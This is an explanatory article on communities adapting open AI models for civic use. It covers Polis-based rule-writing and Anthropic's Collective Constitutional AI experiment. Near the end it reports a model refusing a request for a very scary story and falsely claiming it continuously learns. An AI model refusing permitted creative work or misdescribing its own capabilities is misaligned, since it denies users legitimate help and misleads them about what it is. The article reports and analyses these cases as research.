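# Locally governed fine-tuning of open AI models for community and civic use

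## What is a locally governed model?

An AI language model is locally governed when the community it serves decides its rules, data, deployment and shutdown. The idea became practical once developers began to publish models that anyone can download, run and modify. A town, the speakers of a minority language or a members' association can adapt such a model for far less than it would cost to build one. Few projects meet this definition in full. Most give the community some of these powers and leave the rest with a company, a research group or city hall. It therefore takes some care to work out what a given project changed and who made the final decisions.

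### Weights and openness

A language model produces text by passing its input through a large network of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection in that network. Nobody types them in. During training the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever it makes mistakes. The first and largest stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A town therefore starts from a base model, meaning an existing model that it goes on to adapt. (Developers often use the term more narrowly, for a model fresh from pre-training.)

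How much a town can do with a base model depends on what the developer has released. People can use a closed model only through the company's app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it on their own computers. More than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models meant for adaptation to many tasks) were open-weight in 2025, according to OECD figures in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

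People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to include the weights, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, because developers cannot always share it. A fully open model also includes the training data.

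A current example is Apertus, a Swiss family of models from two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists five things a developer has to open: weights, data, code, training recipes and values. Opening the values means publishing a charter of the principles behind the model's behaviour. A town could look up what data Apertus was trained on, which it cannot do with most open-weight models, but it would still have to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the model.

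Release is also irreversible. A developer cannot take back a copy that a town has stored, and a town cannot recall an adapted version it has published.

### Four ways to adapt a model

Suppose a developer wants to put up a four-storey apartment building on a street zoned for two storeys, and the planning board meets in three weeks. A resident asks the town's online assistant whether the developer can do this and how to object. An unadapted model will probably describe how zoning disputes generally go.

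The town's cheapest remedy is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. It might require the assistant to cite section numbers, to avoid predicting the board's vote and to send legal questions to the town clerk. But a prompt doesn't always make a model's answers locally relevant. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI, tested models on practical questions before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports that most of the models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the testers supplied local context in the prompt.

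Inference-time shaping adds self-checks to the instructions. Inference is the stage at which a finished model produces an answer. In CIP's *Community Models*, a framework for groups that want to steer a chatbot, the model analyses each question against the group's written principles, drafts a reply, evaluates the draft against those principles and revises it. If the town's first draft described the neighbours as obstructive, the model should catch this when it checks the draft against a principle about describing each side fairly. This method requires extra computing for every question and does not change the model's weights.

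Retrieval supplies knowledge by searching a collection of documents when someone asks a question and adding the relevant passages to the model's input. For the zoning question, these would be the height limits, the developer's application and the rules for public comment. If the council amends the code, the clerk can replace one file the next morning.

Fine-tuning is the only one of the four that changes the weights. The town trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples, say two thousand past questions with answers that its planners approved. Often it trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original ones fixed. The model retains what it learns without needing it in the prompt, but adding Tuesday's amendment would require another round of training or, more sensibly, retrieval alongside the fine-tuned model. The amount of data also matters. *What If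 Municipal Governments Built Their Own AI Models?*, from the research institute Data & Society, uses translation as an example. Google's platform needs upwards of 30,000 pairs of matching sentences for a meaningful improvement, while a group of cities might collect 1,000. The paper suggests that with so few pairs, cities may do better to improve an existing system than to train a new one.

A town can use the first three methods on a closed model through an API. Some companies, including OpenAI, also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights, so a town that has fine-tuned a model may not hold it.

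The word "constitution" causes similar confusion. It means a written list of principles that a model is trained or instructed to follow. In the original method, Constitutional AI, developers train a model on answers revised to fit the constitution, then train it again with feedback based on the constitution. In CIP's framework, the model uses the constitution while answering, so a group can write one without changing the model's weights.

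### What a community can control

For the town assistant, control comes down to six decisions:

- Which base model to start from. This fixes the licence, the languages the model handles well and whatever values its developer trained into it.
- What data to use, both the examples for fine-tuning and the documents for retrieval.
- What the written rules require, for instance whether the assistant may offer an opinion on the four-storey building.
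- Which tests the assistant has to pass before residents see it, and who marks the answers.
- Where it runs. On the town's own machines, residents' questions can stay there. On a company's servers they leave the building.
- Who can change it or switch it off.

A project can be fully local on one of these and not at all on another. In Milwaukee, city plan commissioner Tarik Moody spent four weeks building a prototype that puts the zoning codes, permit forms, map data and planning documents into one interface. The documents are local, but he built the prototype with Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 3, according to the press release *Milwaukee City Plan Commissioner Uses AI* (Urban Milwaukee, 2026). *Collective Narrative Grounding* (2026), by Jacob Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, is also about the data. Based on three mapping workshops with 24 community members, it describes how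 to turn local stories into structured records that an AI system can draw on under the community's governance. This gives people some control over what information the system has about their area, but not over the model that processes the records. The groups in CIP's trials controlled the written rules.

In 2023, New York City released a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to explain city rules to business owners. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found answers that would have led businesses to break the law, for example by taking a cut of employees' tips. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would take. A new mayor then called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, as recounted in The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city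 could have shut the chatbot down at any time, but it seems that nobody the city had to listen to had tested it before the launch.

A town that runs its own copy of a model is responsible for maintaining it. The town has to notice when a fix is available and install it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix the model for every customer at once.

### Who counts as the community

A municipality is the obvious candidate to govern a local model, since it has borders, a budget, elections and legal duties to residents. A language group is a less obvious one. The law requires Boston to offer services in Cape Verdean Creole, which has more than 40,000 speakers in the metropolitan area, but Google's free translation tools, which many city employees rely on, do not support it. Data & Society, which describes the case, suggests that cities could build or adapt a model together and that a governing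 board from the language group could help oversee it. The city would bring the legal duty and some of the money, and the speakers, many of whom live outside the city limits, would judge whether the translations are good.

Associations can also govern a model for their members. CIP worked with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison terms. The Second Life members wrote that the model should always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. A parole department writing rules for the same people might well have reversed the order, so the rules can depend on who counts as the community.

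The zoning dispute has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The neighbours are residents, but the developer may not be, and most of the people who would rent the new apartments live elsewhere and have no vote in town.

### Arnstein's ladder

Even when people agree on who belongs to a community, its members may not be the ones who make the decisions. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides the usual measure of participation, with eight rungs ordered by how much power citizens have over the result. The right-hand column applies these rungs to the town assistant.

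| Rung | Arnstein's group | What it could look like for the town assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | The town seats residents on an advisory board to win support for a product it has already bought |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | The town answers complaints with classes on how to phrase questions |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The town posts the assistant's rules on its website |
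| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The town surveys residents, then writes the rules itself |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few residents join the rules committee, where officials can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials negotiate the rules, and neither side can change them alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats on the board that sets the rules |
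| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A residents' body runs the assistant and sets the terms on which outsiders can alter it |

Arnstein's cases show how much the rungs differ. At one meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that they were participating in planning just by being there, then asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents rewrote the city's application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to negotiate over any plan before it reached the city council. Arnstein counts that as partnership. New Haven's Hill neighbourhood later reached delegated power, with eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. No Model Cities programme reached the top rung, because the city council always kept final approval.

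That last point also applies to models. A town could own its model outright, run it in city hall and still be on the first rung.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to AI and ask anyone who proposes a participatory scheme to say which rung it occupies. They place open-ended citizen input, including the kind they favour, largely at tokenism. It can reveal where a model's behaviour departs from its stated values, but in their view only a body with delegated authority can settle a conflict or write the text. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) found that most earlier projects stopped at consultation. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's Claude, but the company used only one publicly voted principle in its later models.

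Arnstein conceded that the ladder is a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. Peter and Devlin cite other scholars who decline to rank forms of participation at all, because complete transfer of ownership need not be the goal. This is a reasonable objection to treating the top rung as always the best one, but the ladder still works as a way to record who decides.

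### Three civic uses

How much the rung matters depends on what the model is for. The most common use is answering residents' questions about services. Miami's code compliance chatbot draws on municipal code sources and works in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole (City of Miami, 2026). Mount Vernon, New York, bought a similar tool for a buildings department that gets over 600 calls a week, according to News 12's *Mount Vernon launches AI tool to connect residents, businesses to Buildings Department*. The danger, which New York City encountered, is that somebody acts on a confident wrong answer.

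A model can also support staff. Purohit and Axelrod's *Could Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models Help Make Local Zoning Codes...* points out that they find zoning documents difficult too. Chattanooga, Tennessee, has kept its city-code chatbot internal while employees test it, according to Govlaunch, a catalogue of local-government projects. A planner who knows the code can catch an error before it reaches a resident, but automation bias, the tendency to trust automated answers more than one should, weakens this safeguard.

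The third use is assisting public deliberation. Before the hearing on the four-storey building, the assistant might summarise three hundred written comments, explain each side's case to the other or suggest wording for a compromise. Peter and Devlin used a related tool, a chatbot that advises voters, as a test case for their argument that a model's values have to suit its use. For much of this work, no official text contains the right answer, and choosing what to mention first or which objections to treat as minor can favour one side. Residents can check a height limit against the code, but to discover that a summary left out the renters' views, they would have to go back to the three hundred comments.

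## Why would a community want its own model?

For some communities, the tools their city relies on do not work in their language at all, which is easier to notice than a slanted summary.

### Boston's missing language

Boston has had a language-access law since February 2016, according to the City of Boston's *How can the Office of Language and Communications Access help you?*. Boston City Council's *An Ordinance Amending City of Boston Code, Ordinances, Chapter VI* (2021) reports that residents speak more than 140 languages and that 111,409 of them speak English less than "very well". It lists Cape Verdean Creole among the five most spoken languages after English. The city has promised to translate vital documents into eleven languages, including Cape Verdean Creole. If it lacks the money, it attaches a notice explaining how to request a translation, according to the policy in the City of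 Boston's *LCA Language Demographic Data Report* (2023).

Google's free tools don't support Cape Verdean Creole. The language has about 40,000 speakers in the Boston area, a large group locally but tiny next to Google's user base.

A city can ask a vendor for changes, but it may not get an answer. In 2023 San José asked Google about privacy and data use in its translation services. According to Data & Society, Google ignored the request, partly because it has so many customers. San José responded by inviting other governments to ask together. The slides in the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* (2023) list Austin, Boise and Cleveland among the cities welcomed to a meeting on 7 November 2023. By August 2025 the resulting GovAI Coalition included more than 850 public agencies.

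The coalition has mostly helped its members buy AI. It publishes standard contract clauses and a FactSheet where vendors disclose technical details of their systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). San José also still buys AI services. Its council has used Wordly, a commercial translation service, since 2024, and the mayor reports a surge in Spanish speakers taking part (Business View Magazine, *More Cities Are Looking to Expand Multilingual Access to Services*).

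Boston's case is stronger, because better contract terms do not help if no vendor supports the language. But Data & Society describes a gap in Google's translation tools, and a general-purpose language model might do better. The city could find out fairly cheaply by asking Creole speakers to grade a few hundred of the model's translations.

### Who decides how a model behaves?

Peter and Devlin, two researchers at King's College London, make an argument about alignment, the work of steering a model towards the behaviour its developer wants. Their argument would apply even if every tool worked well in Creole. They borrow the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that powerful institutions shape what counts as knowledge, and that this knowledge in turn makes their power seem normal.

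According to Peter and Devlin, a model's training data contains many conflicting views, and alignment determines which of them the model will repeat. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. This narrows the range of answers the model gives. OpenAI's researchers conceded in their original paper on the method that no system can suit everyone's preferences, and said they had aligned theirs to a specific group. Other companies then build products on the same few models, so the choice affects people who had no part in it. Peter and Devlin argue that collecting ratings from a more diverse group doesn't solve this as long as the company decides how to use the ratings.

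Some companies publish the values they aim to give their models. In January 2026, Anthropic released a 79-page constitution for Claude that gives reasons as well as rules (Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). A town can read the constitution but can't amend the parts it disagrees with.

Peter and Devlin propose three remedies, which they call context, pluralism and participation. Context means stating whom a model is aligned to and for what use, instead of aligning it to "humans" in general. Pluralism means keeping disagreements visible. Participation means giving the people affected some real influence over how developers train and test the model.

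They work these out for two imaginary systems. The first is a chatbot that advises voters. It would draw on trusted sources and lay out the range of reasonable positions. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design it. Peter and Devlin would not let each party run its own version, because they fear echo chambers, and they accept that a central authority may have to settle disputes. The second system generates dialogue for video-game characters. Each community would train its own adapter, license it to the studio and withdraw it if the storyline proved insulting.

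In their one civic example, power moves from foreign companies to democratic institutions, but everyone still shares a single system rather than each neighbourhood having its own model. Nobody has tested either design. Peter and Devlin also admit that many communities lack the money and skills to train an adapter, and that people can use "local values" to excuse oppression.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes a related argument about governments that want their own computing power. Tang considers local computing necessary, but told the AI Now Institute before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit that a country has "given up the sovereignty of alignment" if the model and the rules for governing it still carry the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing. A town that runs a downloaded model on its own machine in city hall is in much the same position, because the model still behaves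 the way its developer trained it to.

Tang adds that local computing could make things worse by letting a distant authority collect data in real time. That seems right for a system a vendor manages remotely. It is less of a worry when the town runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because a file of weights cannot send data anywhere by itself.

Tang's *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025) proposes an alternative that includes assistants tuned to a community's history, dialect and norms. Its main evidence is Taiwan's response to a wave of AI-generated scam advertisements, in which 447 citizens deliberated in groups of ten and parliament passed new laws within months. This is good evidence that ordinary people can set rules for technology quickly, but weaker evidence for community-tuned models, since the outcome was legislation.

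### Do models' values differ from local ones?

Both arguments depend on a gap between a model's values and those of the people who have to use it. Tang's article illustrates the gap with a chart from *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023).

Atari and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations who took the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family, politics and trust. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question and measured how closely these tracked each nation's average answers. Across the 49 nations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United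 States and Uruguay and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Newer models still lean the same way, though "American" doesn't quite describe it. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 questions on which countries disagree sharply. Its answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86). The United States came 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28).

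Pourdavood also reports that on 31 of 47 questions Claude's answer fell outside the range of all 90 national averages, and describes these answers as positions no human population holds. The result is less dramatic than that description suggests, because a national average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone in the country picks the same extreme answer. Even one very tolerant person in Denmark would fall outside the range on many of the same questions.

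A town can't avoid the American lean by choosing a base model from elsewhere. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. All twenty models gave answers closer to the Americans'. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, made little difference. Small open models, which a town could run most easily, may also be harder to predict. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that they differ from one another more than large closed models do.

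All these measurements call for some caution. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested twelve models on ten survey questions, rewording the instructions and repeating the runs. All ten of the models they could place fell on the self-expression side of a standard cultural map, which fits the earlier findings. But in 42% of the model-question pairs, rewording and rerunning produced more variation than there was between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. The general lean toward self-expression therefore looks solid, but finer claims, such as that a particular model is closer to Germany than to Sweden, do not.

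Apart from the values they express, models can also misjudge what people in different societies think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday situations, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a given setting. The models put the differences between societies at less than half their real size, and for many situations they were poor at telling which societies were stricter. Their errors were larger for less developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

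All of these studies compare countries, so it is unclear how much of this applies to a town. Two neighbourhoods of Boston probably differ less than Germany and Libya do, and they may differ on issues, such as parking, that the World Values Survey doesn't cover.

A difference between a model's answers and a community's views is not always a fault in the model. Many of the Western-leaning answers examined in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) are often associated with human rights. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Claude's answers in Pourdavood's test include complete opposition to parents beating their children. If most people in a town disagreed, that would be a poor reason to retrain the model.

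### Couldn't a city just buy or prompt what it needs?

Towns cannot download the strongest models, which are commercial, and they already use commercial tools. For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages, and concluded that many of their governments use consumer AI tools.

Hartford, Connecticut, has bought real-time translation from Google for its council and school board meetings, according to Route Fifty's *Connecticut city turns to AI to increase trust in local government* (2025). Government Technology's *Hartford Deploys AI for Real-Time Translation of Meetings* reports that the service came with a wider move from Microsoft's office software to Google's, which the city expects will save it $2.1 million over five years. A home-made model seems unlikely to compete with Google's service for Spanish.

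The AI tools a city buys can also fail. San Francisco has no plans to adopt AI translation for public meetings because officials doubt its accuracy and cultural competence. In a test reported in the San Francisco Public Press' *As Bay Area Cities Adopt Real-Time AI Translation for Public Meetings*, such software turned "budget" into "butter". But a city can deal with errors like this without owning the model. Royall's *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025) suggests that cities use performance benchmarks to negotiate with vendors. The City of Boston says it has hired community organisations to check translations into Haitian Creole, Vietnamese and Chinese, though those contracts do not cover Cape Verdean Creole.

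Prompting is the other cheap option, and commercial models make some local adjustments even without being asked. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude gave the number of a German crisis line when answering in German, but handled other culturally specific requests generically.

Their values shift much less. Pourdavood added the sentence "I'm writing to you from" and a country's name to 55 requests for advice, using twelve countries in turn. Claude sometimes changed its tone, but in three-quarters of the comparisons with survey data the position behind the advice stayed the same. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with other models, measuring the distance between a model's answers and a country's survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-5.4 the user's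 country reduced the distance only from 0.343 to 0.336, and with the Chinese model Qwen3 the distance grew slightly. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270, so the model had some local knowledge that it did not apply by default. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which matter most for civic uses, remained difficult.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model will adapt by itself once it is told where someone lives. They are less of a problem for a city that writes its own instructions. "I'm writing to you from Egypt" only hints at what the user wants, so a model could reasonably leave its answer unchanged. Neither experiment tested explicit instructions, such as a page of specific rules about how to describe a zoning dispute.

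### Systems that people cannot leave

The case for buying and prompting an existing model is strongest for personal assistants. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can give it standing instructions or switch to a competitor. A community's own chatbot would have to compete with these products for users, and the ones tried so far have seen little use.

A resident who comments on the four-storey building has no such choice. If the town runs the comments through a summariser, she cannot pick a different one or edit its instructions, and may not know it exists. The same is true of several uses Tang lists, including screening welfare applications and grading exams.

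Adapting to each user can also do harm in these systems. The developer and the neighbours should get the same account of the height limit and of each other's objections. Peter and Devlin think their voter chatbot could deepen polarisation if it tailored its advice to each voter's politics. Somebody therefore has to choose one set of rules for everyone. If residents have no say, the vendor and whichever department signed the contract will choose them.

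A city government can also be a distant authority. *Making AI Work for the Public* (2025) describes *On the Porch*, an AI tool that came from a community group fed up with the city's misperceptions of its neighbourhood. But local control needs limits too, because a local majority could write rules that are unfair to renters or anyone else who is outnumbered. Another worry is that many separate models would fragment public life.

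Residents have a good claim to a say over public systems they cannot avoid, but they may not need a fine-tuned model to get that say. They could write the summariser's instructions, choose the tests it must pass or hold a veto over renewing the contract, all with a commercial model. The case for fine-tuning is stronger in Boston, because if a model is poor at Cape Verdean Creole, a prompt is unlikely to fix that. Even there, the first step is to test how well existing models handle the language.

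## How can the public write rules for a model?

Residents who want a say over a system they can't avoid need a way to turn hundreds of opinions into rules a model can follow. In the best-known attempt, a 2023 experiment, CIP and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the winning principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe this model was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

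Anthropic changed the weights of a model it owned, and the research team made the final decision at every stage, so the model was neither local nor open. The method for collecting rules could still work with any model, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a short policy memo, suggests tailoring it to specific communities.

### Who took part

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Its tools could not balance the sample by race.

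The researchers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screen had drawn a lot of spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many more people have heard of ChatGPT than have recently read about AI and discussed it, so the sample is better described as Americans who were already following the subject. A town that copied this screen could exclude many of the residents its assistant is supposed to help.

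Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source tool in which people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Taiwan's government had used Polis to work out rules for Uber. Each participant saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense.

The first participants needed something to vote on, so the researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Some were bland ("The AI should not say racist or sexist things") and others were deliberately contentious, such as one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. In pilots without seed statements, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

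Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. (The paper reports 34, which does not match its own totals.) Using criteria they had set in advance, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

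The team had to use judgement in removing some statements. It cut "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything, which was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023. But a town assistant connected to the buildings department could report a violation, and for that assistant the same statement might be one of the most important on the list.

### How Polis finds groups

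Polis first looks for groups of people who vote alike, because in a simple vote count a large group could outvote a small one on every rule. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain how it finds these groups.

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Most cells are empty, because hardly anyone votes on everything, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

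Polis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the patterns of votes on which people differ most. People who vote alike appear close together. The averages filled in for missing votes pull people who voted on few statements towards the centre, so Polis moves them back out. For example, if someone voted on a quarter of the statements, Polis doubles their distance from the centre.

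Finally, a clustering algorithm called k-means divides the map into groups. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that makes them most compact and clearly separated. Anthropic's experiment produced two. The groups come entirely from the votes, so Polis does not need data on who rents or owns a home.

### The group-aware consensus score

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a statement. It then multiplies these estimates together:

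score = (1 + A₁) / (2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂) / (2 + N₂) × …

For each group, A is the number of people who agreed with the statement, and N is the number who voted on it. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the extra 1 and 2 set each estimate to one half before anyone votes and prevent division by zero.

Suppose 1,000 residents each vote on every proposed rule for the town's assistant, and Polis finds one group of 600 and another of 400.

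| Statement | Agree in group of 600 | Agree in group of 400 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 540 | 120 | 66% | 541/602 × 121/402 ≈ 0.27 |
| Y | 390 | 260 | 65% | 391/602 × 261/402 ≈ 0.42 |
| Z | 325 | 325 | 65% | 326/602 × 326/402 ≈ 0.44 |

X has the most supporters, but Y scores much higher because 65% of each group agrees with Y, while only 30% of the smaller group agrees with X. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says the score protects against a "tyranny of the majority", and that even one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low.

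Z's win is more surprising, because it has the same overall support as Y but the support of only 54% of the larger group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Structure of Bridging* that, for a given number of supporters, the product is highest when equal numbers come from each group, so the score gives extra weight to people in the smaller group. A town might well want this weighting, but it should choose it knowingly.

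The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 if there are two groups and about 0.44 if there are five. A town therefore can't copy a cut-off from someone else's consultation.

The result also depends on how the algorithm groups people. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to a survey in which 2,836 French voters marked every candidate they approved of in the 2007 presidential election. Although 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, he came 11th out of 12 because the particular clusters the algorithm found gave him a low score.

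Missing votes make this worse. In a typical Polis conversation, people cast only about 15% of the votes they could have. When Blair and colleagues hid votes in the French data at random, the Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half remained. When they instead imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, the ranking tended to run opposite to the one from the complete data when few votes remained.

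The participants in Anthropic's experiment cast about 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements. The missing votes probably did less damage than in the French data, because most people agreed on most statements, so it mattered less where the line between the groups fell. But a town still has good reason to ask for more votes per person or use fewer statements.

Blair and colleagues propose scores that don't rely on a single division into groups. To score a statement, they split people into those who approved of another statement and those who didn't, and check how much support the first statement has on both sides. They repeat this for every other statement and average the results. As votes went missing in their tests, these rankings stayed much more stable than rankings based on a single division.

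### From votes to 75 principles

To decide how many public statements to keep, the researchers counted the separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, found 95, and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They matched the number because they wanted the two models to be comparable and thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length.

In practice, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723. With two groups, that means about 85% support in each, or as little as 72% in one if the other is nearly unanimous. This is a demanding standard, but participants agreed with each other a lot. The median score was 0.70, and scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

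Because the median is so close to the cut-off, many statements fell just above or just below it. Each statement received about 139 votes on average. If the two groups were about the same size, a statement near the cut-off would have a standard error of roughly 0.05 from sampling alone. If a different 1,002 people had voted, some of the statements that barely passed would probably have been replaced by others that missed.

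Next, three people independently combined statements that expressed the same idea and settled their disagreements by consensus. For example, "The AI should be honest", "The AI should tell the truth" and "AI should be reliable" became one principle. Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The process produced 75 principles.

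Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's principles beside the company's own 58. By the researchers' count, about half of the concepts overlap. The public list puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also describes behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. Some of the company's principles have no close match in the public list, such as being suitable for children and not posing as a medical authority.

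Some of the public principles are rather odd, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", the one that is "least scary", or the one that is "more convenient".

### What changed in the model

The team used Constitutional AI to train one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's list. Everything else was the same, including the pre-training data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps and the random seed.

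Two of the tests were standard benchmarks of knowledge and school mathematics. For another two, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers turned these choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess, and set the score of Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, at zero.

| Test | Public list | Anthropic's list |
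|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules cost the model nothing measurable in ability or helpfulness. The one visible gap is in harmlessness, where raters preferred the model trained on the company's list. Huang and colleagues call this only just statistically significant, and it is small: 22 Elo points means winning about 53 comparisons out of 100. (The paper labels this score inconsistently, calling it "harmfulness" in one place, but the raters were choosing the response they preferred.)

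The result on bias attracted the most attention. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) uses questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The model trained on the public list had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, religion and nationality. The drop was relatively large for disability, which the public list mentions and Anthropic's doesn't. Huang and colleagues show these scores in a chart but don't discuss the size of the differences.

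Both models' political opinions were closer to those of liberal Americans than conservative ones, and changing the constitution didn't measurably change this. But the answers of the model trained on the public's rules were two to three percentage points less representative of the opinions of every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the model was following the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

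The researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public list explained that it wasn't, while the other declined to take a view. The first model also refused a request for a very scary story, apparently because of the "least scary" principle. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to continuously learn and improve. That is false, since a finished model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. The researchers connect the answer to a principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement", which people presumably voted for because they wanted the model to improve, not just say that it does.

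These results come from a single training run per constitution. Because everything else was carefully kept the same, the constitution is the obvious explanation for any difference. But nobody trained the same constitution several times with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much two runs would differ by chance. The nine bias results all come from the same two models, so they are not separate confirmations.

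The drop in bias, even if real, may not be due to who wrote the rules. The public list also has fewer repeated ideas, more positive wording and an explicit principle on disability, and a company could write a list like that by itself. The experiment does show that a thousand members of the public can produce a list that works for training without making the model noticeably less capable, which was not obvious beforehand.

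### How much of it was the public's choice?

Huang and colleagues chose the screening questions, the seed statements, the moderation rules, the cut-off and the final wording. They published their data, and their paper lists these decisions and describes alternatives, such as keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight in training.

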